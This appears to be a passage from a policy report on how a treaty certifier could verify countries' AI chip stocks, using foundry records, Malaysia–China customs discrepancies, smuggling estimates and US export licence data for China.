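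Epoch AI calculates its component figures from its own sales estimates, so they are not an independent check on Nvidia's sales. If it has the price of a B200 wrong, its memory figure will be wrong too. It can still catch a large overestimate by comparing the result with separate estimates of supply, since the four companies can't have used more memory than the world made. With TSMC's and the memory makers' own records, a certifier could make the same comparison without relying on prices.

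### Wafers that are not yet servers

A wafer in TSMC's log may not become a working accelerator for months. Epoch AI assumes that a chip's logic wafers are used about 12 weeks before the chip is sold, and its packaging and memory about eight weeks before. On that assumption, a wafer from early October becomes a chip that Nvidia can sell around the end of December. Server assembly and installation add to the delay.

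This delay can make an honest annual declaration look false when production is growing quickly. If the computing power produced grows 2.5 times a year, then for a delay of *w* weeks:

power installed in a year ÷ power on that year's wafers = 2.5^(−*w*/52)

With a 12-week delay and immediate installation, the ratio of the computing power installed in 2026 to that of the wafers made in 2026 is 0.81. If assembly and installation take another eight weeks, the ratio falls to 0.70. A certifier who compared the two worldwide totals would find 30% of the computing power missing, even though nobody had hidden anything. The certifier can avoid this error by comparing the year's installations with wafers made 20 weeks earlier, from mid-August 2025 to mid-August 2026. This works only if the delay is fairly steady, and a new chip with production problems could take much longer.

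Stockpiled dies can be packaged long after they are made. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), TechInsights found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C in October 2025, a year after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. If a treaty counted only finished accelerators, a state with 2 million loose dies and enough memory could truthfully leave them out of its declaration, then package 750,000 accelerators after the tiers had been set. A declaration would therefore have to include dies and memory in storage. The parties could count them towards a state's tier at the expected yield, or at least require notice before anyone packaged them.

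### The foundry due diligence rule

The US responded to the Sophgo case with a rule requiring foundries to find out more about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, set out the rule in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Before the rule, a foundry relied heavily on what a designer told it about a chip's performance. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that smaller chips could also exceed its limits. A customer could order a die just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. A contract could also forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and even with access, it's hard to judge a chip's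 performance from the file.

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Foundries must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence for export to any country. They can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the designer, if the designer meets the criteria for "authorized" status, or if the chip passes checks involving an approved packaging company. BIS based the rule on facts a foundry can verify. TSMC knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

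Foundries also have to vet authorized designers and report to BIS on their dealings with them, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. These reports would help a certifier because they link a foundry's output to vetted customers. They would probably have made Sophgo's scheme much harder. But they wouldn't show what the designer did with the chips afterwards, and CSIS warns that even an approved company might be tempted to pass dies on to Huawei.

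It was also unclear for a long time whether the rule applied in full, because its worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader regulation that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House committee believed that TSMC was still following the foundry rule, but in August 2026 it asked BIS to confirm that the rule remained in effect. BIS resolved the matter that November with a new rule, which requires a worldwide licence for certain advanced chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A treaty that relied on these reports would depend on one government continuing to require them.

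### Who could give a certifier access

TSMC could open its records voluntarily, but its customers would object for the same reasons as Nvidia, and its contracts might not allow it. Taiwan's government could pass a law requiring TSMC to cooperate, though Taiwan's standing in an international treaty would itself be a problem.

The US also has considerable power over TSMC, because it applies its export rules to many foreign chips made with American technology, software or tools. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to China. According to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and other customers that it would halt production of their most advanced chips from 13 November. The US can also collect production data through licence applications. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), companies seeking licences for certain AI chips must provide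 evidence about US supply and the use of global foundry capacity.

But the US would have its own tier to protect and an interest in its rivals' tiers. If a certifier received TSMC's data only through the US government, it would have trouble telling whether anything was missing. The certifier would do better to get the records directly from TSMC and compare them with those of the memory makers, two of which, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. If the memory makers had delivered enough stacks for 5 million accelerators and TSMC's records accounted for only 4 million, the certifier could ask all the companies where the remaining stacks had gone.

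## Malaysia and China: customs figures that disagree

A foundry's records cover only sales to its own customers, but if the goods later cross a border, the customs offices on both sides record them. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis that Epoch AI published in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, about six times the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

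Juniewicz calls this pattern "consistent with" the smuggling of about $3 billion of AI chips. This caution is justified, because customs totals don't include chip models or buyers, and two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for harmless reasons.

The direction of the gap fits smuggling, which would tend to produce a large Chinese figure and a small Malaysian one. A smuggler in Malaysia has a strong reason to hide the export, particularly since 2025, when Malaysia began to require permits for exporting powerful US-origin AI chips. The Chinese buyer has much less to hide because, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. If Chinese importers had been dodging taxes, the Chinese figure would have been the smaller one.

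### Freight, markups and timing

China includes freight and insurance in the value of its imports, while exporting countries generally leave them out of export values. Statisticians often allow about 10% for this, which would raise Malaysia's figure from $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion. The real difference is smaller for AI servers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and costs at least $200,000, so air freight at an assumed $10 a kilogram would add less than 1%. Freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to explain the whole gap.

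A trader's markup could have a larger effect. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a server could enter China at twice the price at which it left Malaysia. But doubling Malaysia's figure would still leave $2.6 billion unexplained.

Shipping time explains even less of the gap. A server that left Malaysia in December 2023 and reached China in January 2024 would appear only in China's figures for the period. But the journey takes days by air and a few weeks at most by sea, so for timing to explain the gap, Malaysia would have had to export $3.2 billion of servers to China in the last weeks of 2023, over five times what it recorded for the next two years. Servers that left in December 2025 and arrived in 2026 would have narrowed the gap, because they would appear only in Malaysia's figures. Timing is a more serious problem for a certifier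 who compares single months, because a large order can leave in one month and arrive in the next.

### The codes for AI hardware

The two customs offices may also have classified the same goods under different HS codes. Countries share the first six digits of these codes, but AI hardware can fall under several codes.

| HS code | Official category | AI hardware it can include | Other goods it includes |
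|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare accelerator chips | Processors for phones, PCs and cars |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerators mounted on boards | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some server hardware | Many kinds of add-on equipment |

Analysts have to choose which customs codes to count. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8471.80 for servers and 8542.31 for AI chips. Another analyst could reasonably use 8471.50 for servers and get a different figure for server imports from the same data.

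The codes classify machines by type, regardless of speed. A $300,000 server with eight accelerators and a $5,000 server that handles a company's email are both processing units. Heading 8471 as a whole also includes laptops. World Trade Atlas, which groups such codes to study the AI supply chain, warns that they cover all processors, controllers, memory and computer assemblies. OEC puts world imports under 8542.31 at $304 billion in 2023, so a few billion dollars' worth of accelerators could easily go unnoticed.

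A certifier who checked only the customs codes for chips would also miss chips that arrive inside machines. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the US needs to import about 15% of the world's chip production, but it reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of world chip imports. Many of the remaining chips probably entered inside phones, computers and servers.

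If Malaysian exporters declared goods as computer parts and Chinese importers declared the same goods as servers, a gap would appear without any smuggling. The certifier could test for this by adding the totals for headings 8471 and 8473 in each country's records. If the gap disappeared, classification would be the likely cause. Including heading 8542 would be less helpful, because Malaysia packages and tests so many ordinary chips that trade in them could hide a $3.2 billion discrepancy.

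Shippers can also misclassify goods deliberately. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to AP's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the shipment had got through, Malaysia's export figures for servers would have omitted it.

The number of machines would be more informative than their value. Customs offices usually record quantities for computers, so a certifier could divide China's $3.8 billion by the number of servers it imported. An average around $300,000 would point to AI servers, while $5,000 would mean China had bought about 760,000 ordinary ones.

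### Made in Malaysia, sold through Hong Kong

Country of origin is the hardest innocent explanation to rule out. Customs offices normally list an export under its last known destination, but China lists an import under the country where the goods were made. Suppose a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it to a trader in Hong Kong, who resells it to a company in Shenzhen. If the factory doesn't know about the second sale, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. China treats Hong Kong as a separate customs territory and records an import from Malaysia. Both entries are correct, but the server's full value appears in China's imports from Malaysia and not in Malaysia's exports to China.

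Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in the state of Johor in 2023. Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, and that capacity can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At an assumed $200,000 a rack, $3.2 billion would buy 16,000 racks, or just over three months of Super Micro's maximum output there. Chinese companies could lawfully buy ordinary servers throughout the period, and until April 2025 they could also buy servers containing H20s.

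Hong Kong's statistics offer a way to test this, because they break down re-exports by origin and destination. If they showed about $3 billion of Malaysian-made servers going to mainland China, accounting differences could explain the gap. The trade could still be illegal, since US chip controls cover Hong Kong as well as the mainland and smugglers use the same route.

The origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. Under the rule, China should list a server assembled in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia as Taiwanese. If importers followed the rule, the $3.8 billion includes only servers assembled in Malaysia, and the amount smuggled through Malaysia could be larger than the gap. If importers instead named the country the goods had come from, the figure could include servers made anywhere.

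Shipping chips through Hong Kong also inflates the world trade total, AEI notes, because UN data count a chip sent from there to the mainland as an export. A certifier who added Hong Kong's and the mainland's imports without subtracting Hong Kong's re-exports would count that chip twice.

### From dollars to chips

The number of chips in the gap depends on what the servers contained. Epoch AI lists the value and number of chips in several alleged smuggling cases, which gives a rough price for each mix of models. The largest is the Super Micro case, in which US prosecutors allege the diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion, with about 80,000 chips:

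$2.5 billion ÷ 80,000 ≈ $31,000 per chip

At that price, $3.2 billion would pay for about 102,000 chips. About half the chips in the case were B200s, so the chips averaged about 1.8 H100e each. With that mix, the total would be roughly 180,000 H100e, but other mixes give quite different results.

| If the gap consisted of | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s | $12,000 | 261,000 | 39,000 |
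| H100s | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| The mix in the Super Micro case | $31,000 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| The mix in the Megaspeed case, mostly B200s | $34,000 | 94,000 | 210,000 |

The H20 row uses Epoch AI's figure for China's legal purchases of that chip, almost $18 billion for about 220,000 H100e. If Chinese importers declared the resale price, at double the manufacturer's, all the quantities would be half as large.

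Malaysian seizures provide a rough check on these prices. The 30 servers in the October 2026 case were worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* describes an earlier seizure of 72 servers worth about $13 million, or $181,000 each. If each server held eight chips, those values equal about $51,000 and $23,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The prices in the table mostly fall within that range, though customs officials did not disclose which chips they found.

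Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e. At 180,000 H100e, the customs gap would be about 27% of that estimate. The estimate relies on court cases and reporting about China's black market, so the customs gap is a different kind of evidence. The two figures can't be added, because some of the servers in the court cases may also be in the gap.

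A gap of this size could put Malaysia in the wrong tier. Suppose it really had 100,000 H100e, and smugglers had taken another 180,000 out of the country undeclared. Its expected stock would be 280,000, above the 250,000 threshold in the earlier example. The certifier could correct this by subtracting China's recorded imports from Malaysia instead of Malaysia's recorded exports to China. But if some of the servers had gone through Hong Kong, the certifier would subtract them twice, once as Malaysian exports to Hong Kong and again as Chinese imports.

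The import figure is the better one to use for China's own stock balance. But China published that figure when it did not affect a treaty tier. If a higher figure brought heavier treaty obligations, China would have a reason to understate its imports or stop publishing them.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The April 2025 total was $2.74 billion, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). That brought the total for the first four months of 2025 to $6.45 billion, more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024.

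Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* and TrendForce both described these figures as imports of GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI, but the Taiwanese category was computer systems. Both articles relied on the same post on X, which cited Taiwanese government data. TrendForce gave $2.40 billion for March, $527 million more than Tom's Hardware, though both credited Taiwan's trade agency. One of them may have used a different group of codes, or the agency may have revised its data. At the Super Micro price, the difference would buy about 17,000 chips.

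One explanation for the surge is that Malaysia was building data centres. The country had attracted more than $25 billion in data-centre investment in the previous 18 months, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, published in early 2025. Companies also had reason to buy early because the AI Diffusion Rule, due to take effect in May, would have restricted shipments.

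US officials worried that the servers were moving on to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted to be sure that the servers didn't "suddenly move to another ship". A third possibility is that some of the hardware went to the server factories in Johor, which could lawfully export the finished racks to other countries.

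Electricity records could help distinguish between these explanations. If the whole $6.45 billion had gone on AI servers at the Super Micro price, it would have bought about 206,000 chips. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, they would need about 300 megawatts. Malaysia's power companies would know whether data centres had added anything close to that. A large shortfall would suggest that the chips had left the country, were still in warehouses or had never been AI chips.

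Data-centre growth and smuggling could both have contributed. Taiwan exported $11.3 billion of computer systems to Malaysia between January 2024 and April 2025. Even if these systems made up the entire $3.2 billion customs gap, more than 70% of the exports would have stayed in Malaysia or gone to countries other than China.

### Estimating every country's share

Epoch AI has also used customs data to estimate how much of the world's AI computing power has gone to each country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the resulting database, the AI Chip Imports explorer, which launched on 27 October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

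The method combines customs records with data on domestic production. Taiwanese plants package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Most chips must therefore cross Taiwan's border to reach a data centre elsewhere, and Taiwan's export records can show their first destination. The production data matter mainly for China, whose own chips may never cross a border.

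A chip's first destination is often a server factory. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a study of US customs data, finds that Mexico is a key market for both imports and exports of such goods, and that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in them. A chip might go from Taiwan to a Mexican factory and then to a data centre in Texas. An analyst who counted imports without subtracting exports would count that chip in both Mexico and the US.

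The explorer is close to a count of chips by territory, unlike Nvidia's billing figures or Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is almost the same as the US share in the explorer, but it is a count by owner rather than by territory.

The US share has also risen quickly. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reported the explorer's results, that share was roughly 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The newsletter also reports that China received 18% of the world's chips by number. If those chips provide about 10% of the computing power, the average chip in China would be about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

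Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and its 90% range corresponds to roughly 1–7%. Including more smuggled chips in an estimate could therefore raise China's share by several percentage points and lower other countries' combined share by the same amount.

The US would remain far ahead under any of these assumptions, but a small error would determine whether a middle-sized state appears to be above or below a threshold. If the world has 20 million H100e, a threshold of 250,000 is 1.25% of the total, and an error of one percentage point is 200,000 H100e. The explorer is therefore much better evidence of which countries are far above such a threshold than of which are just below it.

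### Fifty shipments in detail

Records of individual shipments can list the products and companies that customs totals leave out. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025 and were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one server with eight H100s.

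According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the shipments included A100s, H100s and chips based on the AD102, a processor that Nvidia also uses in gaming cards. Two Hong Kong companies received most of the goods. One of them, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the US tightened its export controls. That was about 65% of the total value, so the trade looks much less regular by value than by number of shipments.

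Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam before continuing to Hong Kong. This may have been innocent, because Vietnam has chip-testing facilities and chips can make several trips before they reach a data centre. It is harder to explain why some valuable shipments had suspiciously round declared values and no figures for freight, insurance or weight. The missing weights prevent a simple check, because a pallet declared as a $250,000 server should weigh far more than a box of loose chips of the same value.

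C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the available records. Its search would miss a shipment that a smuggler declared as "electric components". The 50 shipments are worth only 0.4% of the gap between Malaysia's and China's figures, and many of them went through other countries, so they can't confirm that the gap consists of AI chips. But they show that restricted chips reached Hong Kong through Southeast Asia, and they give an investigator specific companies to question. A certifier would also have to consider that C4ADS gets most of its funding from the US government, according to Tom's Hardware, though other researchers could check the same records.

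### Finer codes and serial numbers

A separate HS code for AI servers would remove much of the confusion. Countries can already add their own digits to the six-digit codes they share, and the US uses ten digits in total. *Trade in AI-Related Products* used a language model to match these ten-digit codes with goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. These goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3%. But the category is much broader than accelerators. Codes also differ between countries after the sixth digit, so Malaysia and China could not easily compare them.

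Treaty parties could agree on the same extra customs-code digits for any server whose accelerators exceed a set computing rate, and require customs forms to state the model and number of accelerators. These changes would separate AI servers from office machines and allow a direct conversion to H100e. They would not resolve the Hong Kong problem unless both countries also recorded the origin and the last port. They also would not stop a smuggler from declaring the wrong code, since a customs officer can't tell a server's computing rate from the outside of its crate.

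Comparing serial numbers would be more useful. At eight chips per server, the 102,000 chips in the earlier estimate would fit in fewer than 13,000 servers, and a computer could compare lists of that length almost instantly. If a serial number appeared in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia and later in China's imports, the certifier would know that the server had moved to China, even if Malaysia had no record of its departure. Freight charges, markups and differences in origin rules would not affect the comparison. The certifier could also ask the last recorded owner in Malaysia what had happened to the server.

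China would have good reason to refuse such a system, because its serial numbers would help the US trace and shut down the companies supplying it. Importers might also give false numbers or stop declaring servers, and the certifier would lose the Chinese customs figures used in the comparison that revealed the gap.

The BIS rule of November 2026 already gives the US a limited way to collect more detail from exporters. Companies need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia and four other countries, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Shipments to US-headquartered buyers are exempt if the exporter reports them every month. The licence files and monthly reports could identify the buyers missing from customs totals, but a certifier would need the US government's permission to see them.

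## US export licences for China: chips approved and chips shipped

Licence files can identify the buyer and the chip model, which customs totals seldom do. On 19 November 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence data that are normally secret. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

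The applications date from December 2025 onwards, and the tables give their status on 11 May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS marked the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped".

### Who could buy what

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same computing rate as the H100 but more memory. In January, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, rather than presuming they would be denied, as it had before.

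*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (EconoTimes and Vishal Mathur, 2026) lists the largest approvals by buyer and supplier.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
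| Other buyers, by subtraction | 283,088 | – |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 |

The Washington Post counted nearly 580,000 approved Nvidia chips, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. Subtracting the four AMD entries from the overall total leaves 579,868, which is consistent with the Post's count, so those four are probably all of AMD's approvals.

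Seven of the ten named entries are for exactly 75,000 chips, which looks more like a limit for each buyer and supplier than what the buyers needed. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested.

Eastland and Ford add that the released document did not specify which chips the buyers had applied for. Most reports assume H200s and MI325Xs, but the January rule also covers less powerful chips, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains, so some of the approvals could be for those. If the usual assumption is right, an H200 counts as 1 H100e. AMD rates the MI325X at 1,307 TFLOP/s, which makes it about 1.32 H100e. The approvals then come to:

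579,868 × 1 + 300,000 × 1.32 ≈ 976,000 H100e

### From approval to installation

A chip has to pass through several more stages before it adds to a state's compute, and each stage has its own record.

| Stage | Record | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Licence application | 3.4 million by 11 May 2026 |
| Approval | Export licence | 879,868 by 11 May 2026 |
| Shipment | Export declaration | None by 11 May; perhaps 75,000–140,000 from Nvidia by 25 October |
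| Delivery | Chinese import entry | No public figure |
| Installation | Operator's asset register | No public figure |

On 11 May, a certifier who counted approved chips as chips already held would have credited China with 976,000 H100e that had not left the supplier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has roughly 2 million H100e, so this would have overstated its total by almost half. The same error would have made a state with no chips appear to hold nearly four times the 250,000 threshold in the earlier example. Mistakes like this are easy to make. The subheading of Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* gives 3.4 million as the number approved, although the article correctly describes it as the number requested.

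A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said the number shipped was "very few", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

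That description soon became outdated. Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. At 2024 H100 prices of $25,000 to $32,000, that would be 75,000 to 96,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were below 1% of data-centre revenue, or less than about $1.1 billion, which would add at most 44,000 chips. Nvidia had therefore shipped roughly 13–24% of its approved chips. The true percentage would be lower if Nvidia had raised its prices to cover the government's share.

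Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China. A certifier who counted all of Nvidia's approved chips in late October would still have overcounted by at least 440,000, and waiting longer would not have corrected the error.

Shipments started slowly partly because China had its own approval process. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company understood its US allowance to be as much as 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. An H200 that Tencent bought under a licence for China could therefore count towards another country's total if chips are counted by location.

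Licences are more useful as a ceiling, because Nvidia cannot lawfully ship more chips than they allow. If China declared 700,000 newly imported H200s when only 580,000 had been approved, the certifier would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. The ceiling needs regular updating. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive approval, so the total may have risen since the May tables.

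### Licence files and export declarations

A licence application describes a planned sale. It lists the seller, the buyer, the intended user and the companies that will handle the goods on the way, along with the quantity, value and purpose.

Applications to export H200s and MI325Xs must include more information than usual. The exporter must identify any customers in certain countries who will use the chips remotely, according to Mayer Brown, and this information could help with a count of compute by use. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and the chips must be independently tested in the US, according to EconoTimes. The rule in the Federal Register also requires the exporter to state how many units of the same product it has already shipped within the US. A certifier could use that number to check the US government's own declaration, although the file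 is meant to control exports to China.

The exporter files the export declaration later, when a shipment is about to leave the US. The electronic filing lists the value, quantity, product code, consignee, port and date. For licensed goods it also includes the licence number, so officials can add up the shipments under each licence and see how much of the allowance remains. With those totals, the certifier would not have needed to estimate H200 shipments from Nvidia's revenue.

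Many chips under US licences would never appear in a US export declaration, because they go straight from Taiwan to a foreign customer. The H200 is an exception because, Dhar explains, Trump required H200s to travel from Taiwan through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff and carry out a security check. This detour creates a US import entry and a US export declaration. It can also make customs totals misleading, since Taiwan may record an export to the US while China records an import of Taiwanese origin. A certifier who relied on Taiwan's figures would add the chips to the American stock unless US export declarations showed that they had left.

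Receipts from the tariff are another check. If importers declared the full sale price, $2.4 billion of H200s would have brought in $600 million. Much lower receipts could mean that importers declared lower values or that some of the chips took a different route.

Neither the licence file nor the declaration can show whether a chip arrived, was plugged in, still works or was resold inside China. They also don't normally list serial numbers, so an inspector who found an H200 in a Chinese data centre could not use these records to tell whether it was licensed or smuggled.

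### The committee's choice to publish

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects the information in companies' licence applications. According to BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), section 1761(h) allows the chair or senior opposition member of a relevant congressional committee to request this information, and BIS honours such requests. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026) explains that the committee may then publish it only if it decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". Inquisitr reports that committee members voted to publish the information, but the committee's release cites the authority of its Republican chairman, Brian Mast.

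Members of Congress had seen some of this information much earlier. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said they had reviewed Nvidia's first H200 licence and found it worrying. The disclosure rules prevented them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

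The May figures became public six months later, at a politically convenient time for critics of the exports. Jensen Huang had lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, and his departure had drawn attention to chip smuggling. Trump was meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, on the day of the release (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). The "national interest" test is so broad that a different committee could have examined the same tables and kept them secret.

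Earlier releases were also selective. In 2021 the committee published figures showing that BIS had approved 113 of 169 licence applications involving Huawei over about five months, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. The figures were for licences, so nobody could have used them to estimate a stock of chips.

A law passed in August 2025 makes reporting to Congress more regular. According to Morrison Foerster's *export control transparency act signed into law* (2025), BIS's reports on certain foreign companies must include the names of applicants and recipients, the description and value of the goods, the status of the application and any checks on how the recipient uses the goods. BIS can publish the aggregate statistics. But the law gives Congress no new access, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export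 Licensing Information to Congress*, and it does not provide for a foreign certifier. A treaty would need either a new exception or the US government's agreement to share each year's files.

### The disputed companies

The committee and Nvidia disagree about some of the companies in Nvidia's licence applications. Dhar reports that many of the applications listed Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems as firms that might install the chips in data centres. Mast called the first two "fake companies", and his committee described them as possible smuggling fronts.

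New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of Maginfra and New Matrix and found them empty. The managers of the industrial park where New Matrix claimed to be based had no record of the company, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to an investment fund on a US trade blacklist, and two analysts thought the company might be a front for firms associated with the fund. This is good evidence that New Matrix was not an ordinary server maker, but it doesn't prove that the company diverted chips.

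It is also unclear exactly what BIS approved. The Business Times reports that New Matrix passed the government's review and could assemble H200s into servers. Mast said only that it would be a "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to the two firms. An application can list several possible installers, so approval does not show which of them, if any, received chips.

Nvidia says its shipments were legal, limited in number and authorised by BIS. In April it also applied to ship more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company with ties to Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation in the US. Nvidia told Dhar that it had not shipped H200s to New Century and would not. If that is true, a certifier who counted applications would have assigned more than 40,000 chips to a buyer that received none.

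AMD says it complies with US export laws. The Commerce Department says several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress received the denials as well as the approvals. It also cites the extra security requirements in the January rule. The approval rate of about one in four gives the department's defence some support, but it is weak evidence that the approved companies were checked carefully. The committee found that every application had rated the risk of diversion as low, so the rating can't help a certifier decide which deliveries to inspect.

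The committee also objected to approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as having military links. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said such companies had received more than 30% of the chips sent to China. The 272,000 chips approved for the four firms are 31% of all approvals, but nobody has published the firms' share of shipments. Only Tencent, with 17% of the approvals, was on the list when BIS made its decisions, according to Eastland and Ford. The Pentagon added the other three in June.

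### Exports that need no licence

Licence files can also make a state's stock look too small, because they omit every chip that didn't need a licence. Nvidia sold most of its China models before the US tightened its rules to cover them. A certifier with only the licence files would therefore miss most of the 400,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates China bought officially, while counting hundreds of thousands of H200s that never arrived.

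According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that suspending the AI Diffusion Rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year.

Nvidia's revenue gives some idea of how much Chinese spending on its products may fall outside the licence system. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of its revenue in the quarter to October. Barkha Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, puts total revenue at $115.8 billion, so those customers spent about $11 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for licensed chips. The remaining $8.6 billion could include gaming cards as well as servers that Chinese companies installed abroad.

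The November 2026 rule brings more of these sales into the licence records, and monthly reports cover some exempt buyers. After it took effect, TSMC and Samsung stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. If those shipments resume, licensed exports could rise sharply in 2027 even if the foundries make no more chips. To tell whether a change in licensed exports came from the rules or from the trade itself, a certifier would need to know which products, buyers and destinations required a licence on each date.

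## The Super Micro case: servers whose papers named the wrong destination

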